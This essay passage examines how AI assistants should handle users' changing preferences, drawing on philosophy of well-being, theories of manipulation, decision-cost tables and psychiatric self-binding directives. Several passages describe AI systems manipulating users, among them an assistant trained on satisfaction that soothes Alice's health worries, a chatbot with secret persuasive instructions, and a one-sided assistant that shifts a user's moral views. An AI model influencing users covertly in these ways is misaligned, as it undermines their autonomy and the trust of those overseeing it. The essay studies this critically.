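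In *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?*, Bykvist gives up the second principle. On this view, only her feelings about a life while she is leading it count, so the comparison is between 0 and 6. Bykvist accepts the consequence that a life can be better for someone even if she wouldn't rank it higher while living it.

Bykvist rejects the reply that a person's successive preferences would agree if they were fully informed. He argues that information helps only with desires that a person holds on the condition that they will last. A person who wants to marry only if she would still want it afterwards will change her mind on learning that she wouldn't. But ideals lack this condition, so someone whose ideal is honesty wants to be honest even in a future in which she has stopped caring about it. This is a problem for any designer who hopes that a better-informed version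 of the user will settle which self to favor.

Bob presents a harder problem for Bykvist's own view. Converted Bob rates his life much higher than original Bob rates his. If the two ratings are comparable, judging each life by how Bob would feel while leading it favours conversion. Bykvist limits his discussion to preferences that are rational, autonomous and authentic, and converted Bob's presumably are not. But then the authenticity requirement protects Bob, and the rule for comparing lives adds nothing to that protection.

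### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, lets every self have a say. He treats a person as a kind of group whose members are her selves at different times. The present self makes decisions on the group's behalf, like the chief executive of a company. For facts about the world she can rely on her present beliefs, because they already take account of what she learned earlier. Her present values don't absorb her earlier ones in the same way, so she has to average them:

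$$V(a) = \sum_{s} P_a(s) \sum_{i} \alpha_{s,i}\, U_{s,i}(a)$$

*P*<sub>a</sub>(*s*) is the probability she now assigns to state *s* if she chooses *a*. *U*<sub>s,i</sub> is the value that her self at time *i* puts on the outcome in that state. The weights α add up to 1.

In one of his cases, Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She values independence, which police work would rarely allow, but she knows that police training tends to make people value conformity. Her past and present selves value a police career at 2, and the self she would become in the police values it at 18. All her selves in the conservation career value it at 6. If α is the weight on her future self, the police career scores 2(1 − α) + 18α, which is higher than conservation's 6 when α is more than a quarter.

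| Weight on Aneri's future self | Police | Conservation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.6 | 6 | Conservation |
| 0.25 | 6.0 | 6 | Tie |
| 0.33 | 7.3 | 6 | Police |
| 0.50 | 10.0 | 6 | Police |

Aneri's values and forecasts are the same in every row, so her choice of career depends only on the weights. Weighting three selves equally would favor joining the police. Since most people choose a career early, a realistic calculation would include many more future selves and favor the police more strongly.

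Pettigrew rejects requiring equal weights because that would make it too easy to abandon one's values. Someone in an oppressive society could score higher by learning to approve of the oppression than by reducing it. He proposes that weights reflect how closely two selves are connected, for instance through shared memories or similar values. If Aneri's future self would differ greatly from her, she can give that self a weight of less than a quarter. The same rule would give little weight to converted Bob, but also to a self who has improved beyond recognition.

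Sacrifice also connects a person's successive selves, which gives Pettigrew a reply to Parfit. Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, giving up time with her friends to practise and to study so that she could support herself. Then her values flipped, and she now wants to study particle physics. She has a university place because of what her earlier selves gave up for music. Pettigrew argues that someone who has justly benefited from another person's sacrifices should give some weight to that person's wishes, and that the same applies between selves. One objection is that Blandine abandoned her own values, whereas a grandmother who made sacrifices for her family died still holding hers. Pettigrew answers that each past self also ceased to exist still holding its values. Readers who think of Blandine as one continuing person who changed her mind will find this answer less convincing.

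His method also has a technical flaw, which he acknowledges and thinks he can repair. In his example, adopting a child called Sophie scores 2 at every time, compared with 1 for not adopting. But if he splits the outcome by whether Sophie is an introvert or an extrovert, and the parent's values swing between 6 and −10 as the parent learns more about her, adopting scores 0. The advice reverses only because the outcome is described in more detail. An assistant using this rule could change its recommendation by dividing a preference into finer categories.

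The formula resembles the averaged template of a growing gallery, but the average has a different purpose. A biometric system keeps old samples as evidence of what the owner's face looks like now, whereas Pettigrew counts old values even when everyone knows the person no longer holds them.

### Values a person can't yet judge

These calculations need scores from future selves. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that nobody can supply these scores for some of life's largest choices. She holds that a rational choice requires knowing what the outcomes would be like for oneself, and that some experiences, such as having a first child, can't be known this way beforehand. Such experiences may also change the preferences by which the person will judge them. She suggests choosing partly on whether one wants to discover who one would become.

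Pettigrew's framework offers a reply by treating future values as one more uncertain fact about the world. If other parents' experience gives a woman a 70 per cent chance of valuing parenthood at 9 and a 30 per cent chance of valuing it at −5, her expected value is 4.8, which she can compare with the value of staying childless. Paul objects that a choice made from other people's statistics isn't authentically her own. That objection would still apply even if an assistant could forecast her reaction very well from the records of millions of users.

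Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), describes people who work towards values they don't yet hold. A student takes a class in classical music because she suspects there is something in it she can't yet hear. The music still bores her, so her present tastes don't explain the effort, and she can't act on a full appreciation that she doesn't have. Callard concludes that such a person acts on a special kind of reason, based on a value she knows she grasps only partly. On this view, the earlier self looks to the later self for the standard.

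A present desire to change explains Pettigrew's example of Giang well. He values seriousness, wishes he valued it slightly less, and could become more playful by spending time with a friend. It explains Callard's student less easily, because she can't say exactly what she wants to come to value. In both cases, an assistant that recorded only what the person enjoys now would work from the wrong preferences, recommending serious films to Giang and no longer playing the student her symphonies.

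### Where an update policy takes a side

None of these philosophers thinks that a preference should win because it was recorded first. Pettigrew gives past values weight because of what earlier selves gave up, and Parfit doubts that even a strong past desire still provides a reason. Later approval isn't enough either, since converted Bob would also approve. Pettigrew criticises the thought "I'll be glad I did it" because the person compares the life she led with the one she missed from the standpoint of the self her choice created.

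There is disagreement about how much an abandoned wish still counts and whether a person should accommodate values she now rejects. Designers of software can't avoid these questions, because every way of updating a user model gives some of the user's successive selves more weight than others. A record that never changes favours the earliest self, while a sliding window favours the most recent. Averaging over a growing window weights past selves by how much they told the assistant, which is a poor measure of what they gave up. Training on ratings that users give afterwards favours the later self.

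Suppose a user spent ten years asking her assistant to keep her evenings free for writing a novel, turned down a promotion so she could write it, and has now lost interest. On Parfit's view, the assistant can stop protecting her evenings. Pettigrew's view implies that she may owe her earlier selves something if she has benefited from what they gave up, for example if she earns her living from the writing skills they practised. That could justify the assistant asking her one question before it stops protecting her evenings, but would hardly justify a sustained effort to make her a novelist again.

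For most of what an assistant stores, such as preferences in tone, food and music, following the user's present self is a sensible default. She lives with the result, and overriding her would need a strong reason. But the default is only as reliable as the process that produced her present preferences. It would also apply to converted Bob, whose scores are identical to those of Diana after her workout.

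## Telling a person's own change from manipulation

Bob and Diana have identical scores, so something other than the scores must make it wrong to convert him and reasonable to nudge her. Many philosophers look at how a preference came about. Manipulation is influence that changes someone illegitimately, but they disagree about what makes influence illegitimate. Five invented users, each with an assistant that notices a change, make these disagreements easier to see.

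| User | Before | Now | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| New parent | Asked for climbing routes and late concerts | Asks about sleep, safety and quiet weekends | Three weeks |
| Recovering gambler | Asked for betting odds every day | Never wants to see odds again, after joining a support group because his wife threatened to leave | Six months |
| Opera listener | Found opera tedious | Asks for recordings daily, after an evening class | Three months |
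| Isolated user | Saw friends often and was training as a nurse | Says she prefers staying in and has lost interest in nursing. Her partner sulks when she goes out | A year |
| Persuaded user | Thought experiments on animals were justified | Thinks they are wrong. The assistant's replies lean that way, but nobody told her so | Three months |

Most people would accept that the changes in the parent, the gambler and the opera listener are those people's own, and would worry about the isolated user. The persuaded user is harder to judge.

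### Size, speed and direction

The parent changed fastest and the isolated user slowest. A person can freely convert to a religion in a single evening, while a controlling partner may need a year of small steps to change someone. An assistant that distrusted large or sudden changes would question the parent and the convert but accept what happened to the isolated user. Distrusting steady change in one direction wouldn't work better, because anyone who is learning something also changes that way.

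Limits on size and speed make more sense as restrictions on the assistant. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a rule of this kind, called bounded influence. It compares the preferences a person would be expected to have under the system's policy π with those she would have under a reference policy π₀. With *d* as a measure of distance, the gap at time *t* and the limit on the total are

$$D_t = d\big(\text{expected preferences under } \pi,\ \text{expected preferences under } \pi_0\big), \qquad \sum_t D_t \le B$$

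A separate limit applies to each step. Both the per-step limit and the total budget are necessary, since a limit of 2 points a week on a 100-point scale would alone still allow a complete reversal within a year. But the total adds up the gap at every step, so a taste the assistant introduced uses up more of the budget every week the user keeps it, even if she is delighted with it. The rule also does not cover the isolated user, whose assistant did not cause her change.

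The size and speed of the change don't distinguish Bob's case from Diana's either, because Carroll and colleagues gave both cases the same mathematical structure. A critic could object that the model is incomplete and designers should add whatever distinguishes the two. Carroll and colleagues accept that more information would help, but doubt that designers could collect all of it from people in an open-ended setting like social media.

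In their model, Bob can score being shown conspiracy theories but not *becoming* someone who wants them. They suggest a useful addition, which is to let people evaluate the change itself. This might better capture whether the change is legitimate.

### Who controls the change

*The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of posts by Nora Ammann, holds that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Whether a change is legitimate depends on the process that produces it, not on the resulting values. Ammann's provisional criterion is how far people determine that process themselves, including whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

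The opera listener passes easily, because he chose the class and could have left it. The gambler could have left his support group too, though he might have lost his marriage. Each time the isolated user tries to reverse course, she faces another week of sulking. The persuaded user could have asked for the other side of the argument, but only if she had noticed that she was hearing only one side. The parent is an awkward case because she may have chosen to have a child but can't pause or undo the experience, and few people would call her new priorities illegitimate for that reason.

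### Bypassing reason, impairing it, or applying pressure

Another approach starts from the premise that a preference is a person's own if it responds to her reasons. Manipulation would then be influence that bypasses reason. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) shows how hard it is to turn this into a definition. If manipulation has to bypass deliberation completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then guilt trips and emotional blackmail don't count, but if any non-rational influence is enough, then graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview both count.

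On the looser reading, exhaustion and love for the baby have manipulated the parent. Massimo Renzo's version avoids this result because it counts a change as manipulation only if someone intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons. The changes in the parent, the gambler and the opera listener then count as their own. A good teacher helps a student hear what is in the music, and giving up gambling probably makes the gambler more responsive to his reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* names addiction and brainwashing as philosophers' favourite examples of threats to autonomy, but adds that philosophers disagree about what separates such threats from ordinary motives.

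The isolated user's partner interferes by making her feel guilty and doubt her judgement. But some of her reasoning may be sound. She knows that if she sees her friends she will have a miserable week, and she decides that seeing them isn't worth it. Some philosophers therefore count non-coercive pressure by itself as manipulation. On that view, her partner's sulking is manipulation, but so is the ultimatum from the gambler's wife.

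Noggle's own theory may separate the two cases. He treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and holds that pressure does this when it leads the target to act against her better judgement. The wife's ultimatum pushed the gambler toward what he thought best if he already believed he should stop. If the isolated user stayed at home on evenings when she thought she should go out, her partner's pressure induced a mistake. The theory is harder to apply once she sincerely believes that staying in is best.

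Whether anyone impaired the persuaded user's reasoning depends on the arguments she heard. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, so the user may have weighed every claim carefully and still been misled.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They base this on the idea that people can weigh only the influences they can see. The definition fits the trial by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot had secret instructions to argue against voters' views. It also suggests that the persuaded user's assistant manipulated her, since nobody told her which way its replies leaned.

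The account has trouble with obvious tactics such as nagging and guilt trips, which, as Noggle points out, everyone notices. The isolated user knows that her partner sulks and knows what he wants, even if she hasn't realised that he is trying to cut her off from other people. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator's *intention* has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide that intention.

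*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discusses how European law should define manipulation by AI, treats covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation that can backfire. If the law banned only hidden influence, an assistant would be free to bring up animal experiments every day until the user agreed with it, as long as it announced that it was going to.

### Manipulation by a system

Many definitions of manipulation require intent, which is difficult to apply to software. In his encyclopedia entry, Noggle imagines an algorithm that tries different notifications and layouts and keeps those that increase purchases. Some of them may work in ways that people would call manipulative if a salesperson had chosen them, although no person did. Michael Klenk's account avoids this difficulty by focusing on carelessness. In his view, manipulators influence people without caring whether their method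 reveals any good reason to change.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) sets out four features to consider: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A recommender, for example, may have an incentive to make its users more predictable. Systems that can easily influence people will often have such incentives, because their rewards usually depend on what people do.

An AI system can have intent without anything like a human state of mind. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* discusses a definition under which a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This distinguishes a systematic pattern from an accident. If the persuaded user's assistant favours one view only because its training texts did, it has no intent in this sense, though its influence is still hidden from her. If its developers rewarded it whenever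 users came to agree, it may have both the incentive and the intent.

### Endorsing the preference

Other accounts rely on the person's own view of their desires. Harry Frankfurt's influential version distinguishes ordinary desires from desires about desires. The gambler may still feel an urge to bet while wanting to be free of it, and on this account the wish to be free of it represents what he really wants. This test handles a relapse better than any other because it explains why a request for odds late on a Saturday night might not represent what he wants.

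The same test fails for the isolated user. If she has come to believe that her friends were a bad influence, she will endorse her wish to stay in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) notes that oppression can distort a person's reflective judgements as easily as her everyday desires. Checking those judgements against further judgements only starts a regress. The persuaded user will also endorse her new view, since she now accepts the arguments for it, and converted Bob would endorse his.

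The meaning of endorsement is also unclear. If it only means acknowledging a desire as part of oneself, an addict's craving can pass the test. If it means approving of the desire, many traits that are plainly a person's own, such as a quick temper, fail.

### Endorsing the process

John Christman's proposal of 1991 shifts the question from the desire to its history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions under which a person is autonomous with respect to a desire. In plainer words:

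1. She did not resist the way the desire was developing when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

This handles the isolated user much better. Even if she never objected, fear and dependence may have kept her from reflecting, so she fails the second condition. The parent and the opera listener would probably pass. Surprisingly, the gambler's wish to abstain doesn't count as autonomous on this wording, however grateful he is now, because he resisted at first. He went to his first meetings angry and only because of his wife's threat.

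Christman later changed the condition from resistance to alienation, a revision that *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) examines. The new test is whether a person who reflects on how she acquired a desire would feel it is foreign to her. The gambler passes this test, but it relies more on his judgement after the change, which the process may have altered.

An assistant can run a version of this test on its own influence. Suppose it finds from its records that it criticised animal experiments in 28 conversations with the persuaded user and defended them in four. It could tell her so and ask whether she minds. If she now thinks the experiments are cruel, she may be glad of whatever changed her mind. It would learn more by asking whether she would also want an assistant to argue for a side she disagrees with seven times as often as for the other.

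### Adapting to fewer options

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the story to describe adaptive preferences, which people form in response to the options they have. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) defines the process as the *unconscious* altering of preferences in light of the available options. Breakey recounts in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that Elster objected that such preferences aren't autonomous, while Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen criticised them on other grounds. They worried that people who have learned to expect very little may be satisfied with it, so their satisfaction doesn't show that they are living well.

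The test rests on the premise that a preference formed because other options disappeared is poor evidence of what the person would choose if those options returned. The isolated user, for example, gradually stopped wanting to visit her friends as each visit became harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* lists both preferences that unconsciously adjust to oppression and excessive deference to other people's wishes among its hard cases.

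The parent fits the description too. She can't go to late concerts with a newborn, and she may have stopped caring about them without noticing why. The gambler adapted deliberately, closing his betting accounts to lose interest. The opera student gained options from the class, and the persuaded user lost none, except in the weak sense that she rarely heard the other side.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences as fully rational. Someone who can't become a concert pianist can reasonably come to love teaching the piano. Bruckner separates good cases from bad ones by how the person appraises their own preference. This test accepts the parent's preference, but it has the same problem as endorsement, because the isolated user may also appraise hers favourably. A narrower test would count against a preference only if injustice had removed the other options. It would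 distinguish the isolated user from the parent, but an assistant would have to recognise injustice from one person's messages.

Philosophers also disagree about whether accepting mistreatment shows any defect in the person. *Adaptive Preferences: An Empirical Investigation of Feminist Perspectives*, a survey of lay opinions about a woman who endures domestic violence, describes two groups of theories. One holds that women who accept abuse are irrational, lack autonomy or aren't acting in accordance with their identity. The other holds that acceptance can be a sound response to the alternatives they have. If the isolated user has no money and nowhere else to live, keeping the peace may be her best choice.

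### Where the tests disagree

The table lists each test's most natural verdict on the facts as described. "Own" means the test gives no reason to doubt the change.

| Test | New parent | Gambler | Opera listener | Isolated user | Persuaded user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the person steer the process? | Unclear | Own | Own | Suspect | Unclear |
| Did someone impair the person's reasoning? | Own | Own | Own | Suspect | Unclear |
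| Did someone apply pressure? | Own | Suspect | Own | Suspect | Own |
| Was the influence hidden? | Own | Own | Own | Unclear | Suspect |
| Does the person endorse the preference? | Own | Own | Own | Own | Own |
| Did the person accept the process (Christman, 1991)? | Own | Suspect | Own | Suspect | Unclear |
| Did the preference adapt to fewer options? | Suspect | Own | Own | Suspect | Own |

Only the opera listener clearly passes every test. A majority vote across the tests would single out the isolated user, as most people would, but the tests overlap and the details of her case are unusually clear. A vote doesn't settle the persuaded user's case, because three of the seven results depend on facts about her conversations.

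Some philosophers think no single definition of manipulation will work. According to Noggle's survey, Shlomo Cohen describes manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting a weakness or concealing the method, none of which is required. On this view, influence can be more or less manipulative, with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practice it is often more useful to name the feature that seems wrong and ask whether it is a problem. This approach suits an assistant, which can check for a one-sided argument or an undisclosed sponsor without a theory of manipulation.

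### What an assistant could observe

The assistant never sees manipulation directly, but five kinds of evidence are relevant to the tests. Each also has an innocent explanation.

| Evidence | What the assistant could check | An innocent case that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Who introduced the idea | Whether the user raised it before anyone else did | A teacher introduced the opera listener to opera |
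| Disclosure | Whether anyone told her about a sponsor, an instruction or a known lean | Nobody explains to a new parent how lack of sleep affects her |
| Who gains | Whether the change benefits the source at her expense | The gambler's wife gains from his recovery |
| Alternatives | Whether she heard the other side, or still has other options | The parent has stopped asking about climbing |
| Persistence | Whether the change lasts when she is away from the source | A convert may lapse after leaving a congregation |

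An assistant has far better evidence about its own influence than about anyone else's. It may know the isolated user's partner only from passing remarks, but it could have a record of every conversation with the persuaded user. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use language models in practice, offers categories for checking such records. One, value judgement distortion, includes confident moral verdicts that a user adopts uncritically. Developers could check the assistant's replies about animal experiments for such verdicts, and look for signs that the persuaded user challenged any of them.

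A preference change that disappears during a month without the assistant was probably not very deep, but one that lasts isn't necessarily the user's own. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which chatbots tried to make people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, and the shifts were still present 14 days later. By contrast, most of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured on policy opinions had faded by the time they contacted participants again. The two studies covered different questions, so it's unclear whether the moral shifts would also fade. Even if they would, an assistant that waited two weeks and then recorded whatever remained would have stored the effects of deliberate persuasion as the user's own values.

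The isolated user and the parent pose a further problem, because neither is ever away from the source. If a friend invites the isolated user to stay for a week, or the parent's mother offers to babysit, what each then asks for is better evidence than months of ordinary conversation.

### False alarms

The direction test in biometrics checks whether successive updates all point the same way. This was an easier problem, because every poisoning attack pulled the template toward one particular face and the researchers knew which sequences were attacks. Even so, with the threshold set to make false alarms and missed attacks equally frequent, the test wrongly flagged more than a tenth of honest updates when the owner wore glasses or sunglasses. Manipulation has no fixed direction, since a controlling partner, a salesperson and a one-sided assistant push toward different ends, and a teacher may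 push toward any of them.

Suppose, generously, that an assistant could combine the five kinds of evidence into a check with a 7 per cent error rate in each direction, and that 1 in 100 lasting changes is manipulated. Among 10,000 changes, it would catch 93 of the 100 manipulated ones and wrongly flag 693 of the other 9,900, so nearly nine in ten of the changes it flagged would be people's own.

A real error rate would be hard to measure. Engineers can label a photograph as the owner's or an impostor's, but the seven tests would give the gambler conflicting labels. A phone can also require a passcode when a match is uncertain, but the isolated user's word can't serve as a similar check because its reliability is in question.

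### When refusing to follow a change is the wrong

An assistant that suspects manipulation may keep the old record. But if it keeps suggesting concerts to the parent and asks whether someone has been pressuring her, it is influencing her too, and it treats her as someone who can't be trusted to know what she wants. A religious convert whose assistant keeps quoting her old doubts back to her has an even stronger complaint. Ammann's principle also covers this case, because the assistant would be obstructing a legitimate change.

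The encyclopedia's entry on autonomy describes paternalism as interfering with a person's actions or knowledge, against her will, for her own good. It says that respect usually requires treating an adult as autonomous once she is above a basic threshold, even if outside pressure somewhat limits her. Interference might still be justified, but it shows her less respect than letting her make her own mistakes. On this view, the assistant would not be entitled to overrule the isolated user just because it was right about her partner.

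People can also call an influence manipulative because they disapprove of the choice it led to. Noggle's entry cites Sarah Skwire's criticism of two economists who identified manipulative marketing partly from purchases they considered irrational. She thought this showed contempt for the choices of people poorer than the economists. An assistant might similarly mistake a user's own change for manipulation if its developers found that kind of change, such as becoming religious or leaving a career to raise children, harder to understand than the reverse.

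The suspicious assistant can't avoid influencing the isolated user, but it would need a separate justification for hiding her partner's messages or exaggerating the dangers of staying, even if it aimed to steer her toward safety. Noggle makes a similar point against defending nudges on the grounds that some influence is unavoidable. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle one of them to push a rival for a job out of the door on purpose.

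Manipulation is still a problem when it is well meant. In Noggle's example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend may be justified on balance, but an honest way to help would have been better. Many users would probably say the same of AI assistants. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence its users, with many saying they wanted to make their own decisions.

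An assistant can still act on what it sees. In *Adaptive Preferences*, Khader warns that defining adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy encourages others to discount what deprived people say about their own lives. She suggests defining them instead by their effect on well-being, understood in a way that allows for cultural differences. An assistant that took this approach could respond to the isolated user's loss of her friends and training by telling her how to resume her nursing course or where to get confidential advice. It wouldn't first have to decide that her wish to stay at home isn't really hers.

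## When to update, when to ask and when to hold firm

The isolated user's assistant still has to plan her weekend, even if it doesn't have to judge her wish to stay at home, so it needs to know whether she likes company. It can update its record to match what she now says, ask her about the change, or keep the old record for now. The best choice depends on how likely each explanation of the change is and how much harm each mistake would do.

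### Costs and probabilities

Suppose a user's recent messages conflict with something important in her record. The assistant estimates a probability of 0.5 that she is in a passing mood, 0.3 that she has changed lastingly and of her own accord, and 0.2 that someone has manipulated her. These probabilities and the harms that follow are made up. Storing a mood as a lasting preference does 4 units of harm, storing the result of manipulation does 10, and keeping the old record when she has really changed does 6. Asking her a question does 1 because it interrupts her.

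If the assistant asks, it updates when the user confirms that her preferences have changed and holds firm when she doesn't. We assume that a user in a passing mood always says so, and that a user whose preferences have really changed always confirms it. A manipulated user could answer either way.

| Response | Passing mood | Own lasting change | Manipulation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
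| Update | 4 | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Hold | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Ask, if 1 manipulated user in 10 confirms | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Ask, if 7 manipulated users in 10 confirm | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2.4 |

The last column weights each loss by its probability, so updating has an expected loss of 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 4. If *q* is the share of manipulated users who confirm, asking has an expected loss of 1 + 2*q*, which is lower than that of holding firm only when *q* is below 0.4. If *q* is above 0.9, asking is useless, because so many of the users who say yes are manipulated that the assistant shouldn't update even after a yes.

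A confirmation therefore helps only if it is independent of the influence, as a phone's passcode is independent of its owner's face. The isolated user's partner sulks, and this affects her answer just as it affected her earlier messages, so a yes adds little to what the assistant already knew.

The assumption about moods also makes asking look better than it is. If a quarter of users in a passing mood confirm the change too, the loss from asking rises from 1.2 to 1.7, or from 2.4 to 2.9.

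Someone also has to choose the penalties. If a user hates being second-guessed, so that wrongly holding a record carries a penalty of 14 instead of 6, the expected penalty for holding is 4.2, the worst in the table. Carroll and colleagues think designers can't avoid such judgements and must either build a cautious system that may do too little or take a position on which kinds of influence are acceptable.

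Questions about minor preferences are rarely worth asking. Suppose every mistake about background music counts as a loss of 1, and so does a question. If the chance of a real change is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.3 for holding, 0.7 for updating and at least 1 for asking. The assistant should keep playing the old music until a real change is more likely than not, then switch without asking.

Current models tend to ask too little about uncertain preferences. Dey and colleagues had annotators classify the models' faulty replies, and the most common fault when preferences were uncertain was failing to ask, at 38.8 per cent.

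### How much evidence to wait for

Holding gives the assistant time to collect evidence, but it needs a rule for when to stop waiting. Factories have the same problem when a machine may have slipped out of adjustment and its products vary a little anyway. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum test, which keeps a running score:

$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + \log\frac{P(x_n \mid \text{changed})}{P(x_n \mid \text{unchanged})}\right)$$

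Here *x*ₙ is the latest observation. The score rises when the observation fits a change better than it fits the old pattern, and falls when it fits the old pattern better. The score can't fall below zero, so years of consistent behaviour don't make a later change slower to detect. The test signals a change when the score reaches a set threshold.

Suppose the assistant's notes describe a user as vegetarian. If the notes are still right, one in five of her dinner requests includes meat, because she sometimes cooks for guests. If she has started eating meat, half do. By the formula, a request with meat adds 0.92 to the score and a request without it subtracts 0.47. The ratio is close to two to one, so the assistant can add 2 points for a request with meat and subtract 1 for any other. Requests for chicken, salad, beef and pork would take the score from 0 to 2, 1, 3 and 5.

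The table gives the average waits for this scoring rule, starting from a score of zero.

| Threshold | Requests before a false alarm, if she is still vegetarian | Requests before a signal, if she now eats meat |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 | 6 |
| 6 | 91 | 10 |
| 8 | 254 | 14 |
| 10 | 658 | 18 |

Raising the threshold by 2 delays detection by about four more requests but cuts the rate of false alarms to roughly a third. With a threshold of 8, an assistant that plans five dinners a week would raise about one false alarm a year and detect a real change in just under three weeks.

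Whether three weeks is acceptable depends on the preference. If a user says she has developed a nut allergy, the assistant should record it at once. If she later asks for a walnut cake, the assistant should require much stronger evidence to delete the allergy than it needed to record it.

A stored score would also help with the slow changes that CORE can miss because it doesn't store the evidence it defers. If a user asks for only one recipe a month, always for chicken, the score would reach 8 after four months.

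The test's score rises on average only if more than a third of her requests include meat, so the test could take a very long time to detect a change from one meat dish in five to one in four. It also counts every request as separate evidence, so four meat dishes for one party would be enough to signal a change.

The test detects that behaviour has changed, but not why. A persistent partner or a one-sided assistant can raise the score as much as a real change of mind can. When the test flags a change in an important preference, it is therefore better to ask the user than to update. False alarms also do less harm when the assistant asks first, so the threshold can be lower.

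### Alice's instruction

Sometimes a user says in advance how the assistant should treat her later requests. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant has to override either the plan she made or the wish she has now.

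An explicit correction normally justifies an immediate update, but Alice foresaw this request and asked the assistant not to follow it. Her instruction makes the request weaker evidence of a lasting change. It is still some evidence, because people also change their minds about their own rules.

Carroll and colleagues add a version in which the assistant causes the reversal. Its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied with a diet that might have horrified her earlier self. If the assistant then asks whether she is sure and she says yes, her answer is partly a result of its influence.

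### Self-binding in psychiatry

People have long tried to bind their future selves, and in psychiatry the practice has become law. In a psychiatric advance directive, someone who is well records how they want to be treated in a later crisis. In a self-binding directive, the person goes further and consents in advance to hospital admission and treatment that they expect to refuse during the crisis. This is also called a Ulysses contract, after Homer's hero, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang.

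*Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) compares the rules on directives in three countries. In the Netherlands, a person can revoke a self-binding directive only by meeting the same conditions that applied when she made it, including an assessment of her capacity to decide. Before doctors can treat her against her will under the directive, a second, independent psychiatrist must review the case and a judge must authorise the treatment. In Germany, patients can use a directive to refuse treatment and can revoke it without any formality.

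Gloeckler and colleagues think the German rule makes sense because a patient who revokes a refusal is only agreeing to receive care, which carries relatively little risk. By the same reasoning, a user could easily cancel an instruction never to recommend a doctor, but would find it harder to cancel a limit on gambling.

Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, report that authorisation under the Dutch safeguards can take more than four weeks, although one purpose of these directives is to bring treatment forward. A Dutch interview study, also titled *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, describes very low completion rates since the law took effect in 2008. Dutch doctors rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of a directive, so there is little evidence about how well binding itself works.

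Evidence about advance directives in general is better. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in France of 394 adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, all of whom had had a compulsory admission in the previous year. One group received a directive to fill in and an offer of help from peer workers, who have their own experience of mental illness and are trained to support others. Over the next 12 months, 27.0 per cent of that group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9 per cent of those receiving usual care.

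The reason the offer worked is less clear. Only 54.6 per cent of the first group completed a directive, and only 29 of its 196 members used one in a crisis. Some of the benefit may have come from talking to a peer worker or from thinking through a crisis beforehand. The trial also tested directives that record preferences without making them binding.

Many patients want to bind themselves. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed explanations from 565 respondents to a British survey, of whom 82 per cent endorsed the idea and 12 per cent rejected it. True support could be lower, since only about 5.6 per cent of those invited completed the survey, and the question began by saying that some people thought it was a good idea.

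Of the supporters, 89 per cent said that illness distorts their thinking, but 40 per cent of the opponents considered their thinking valid even when unwell. Ethicists also disagree about this. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* proposes enforcing a directive only once the person has lost the capacity to make treatment decisions. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* observes that such contracts usually apply when the patient is most likely still legally competent.

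Alice is competent too. She may be hungry or tired when she asks for a burger, but she understands what she is asking for. So the main reason patients gave for binding themselves doesn't apply to her, and her assistant would need another justification for refusing.

### Self-exclusion and the one-day wait

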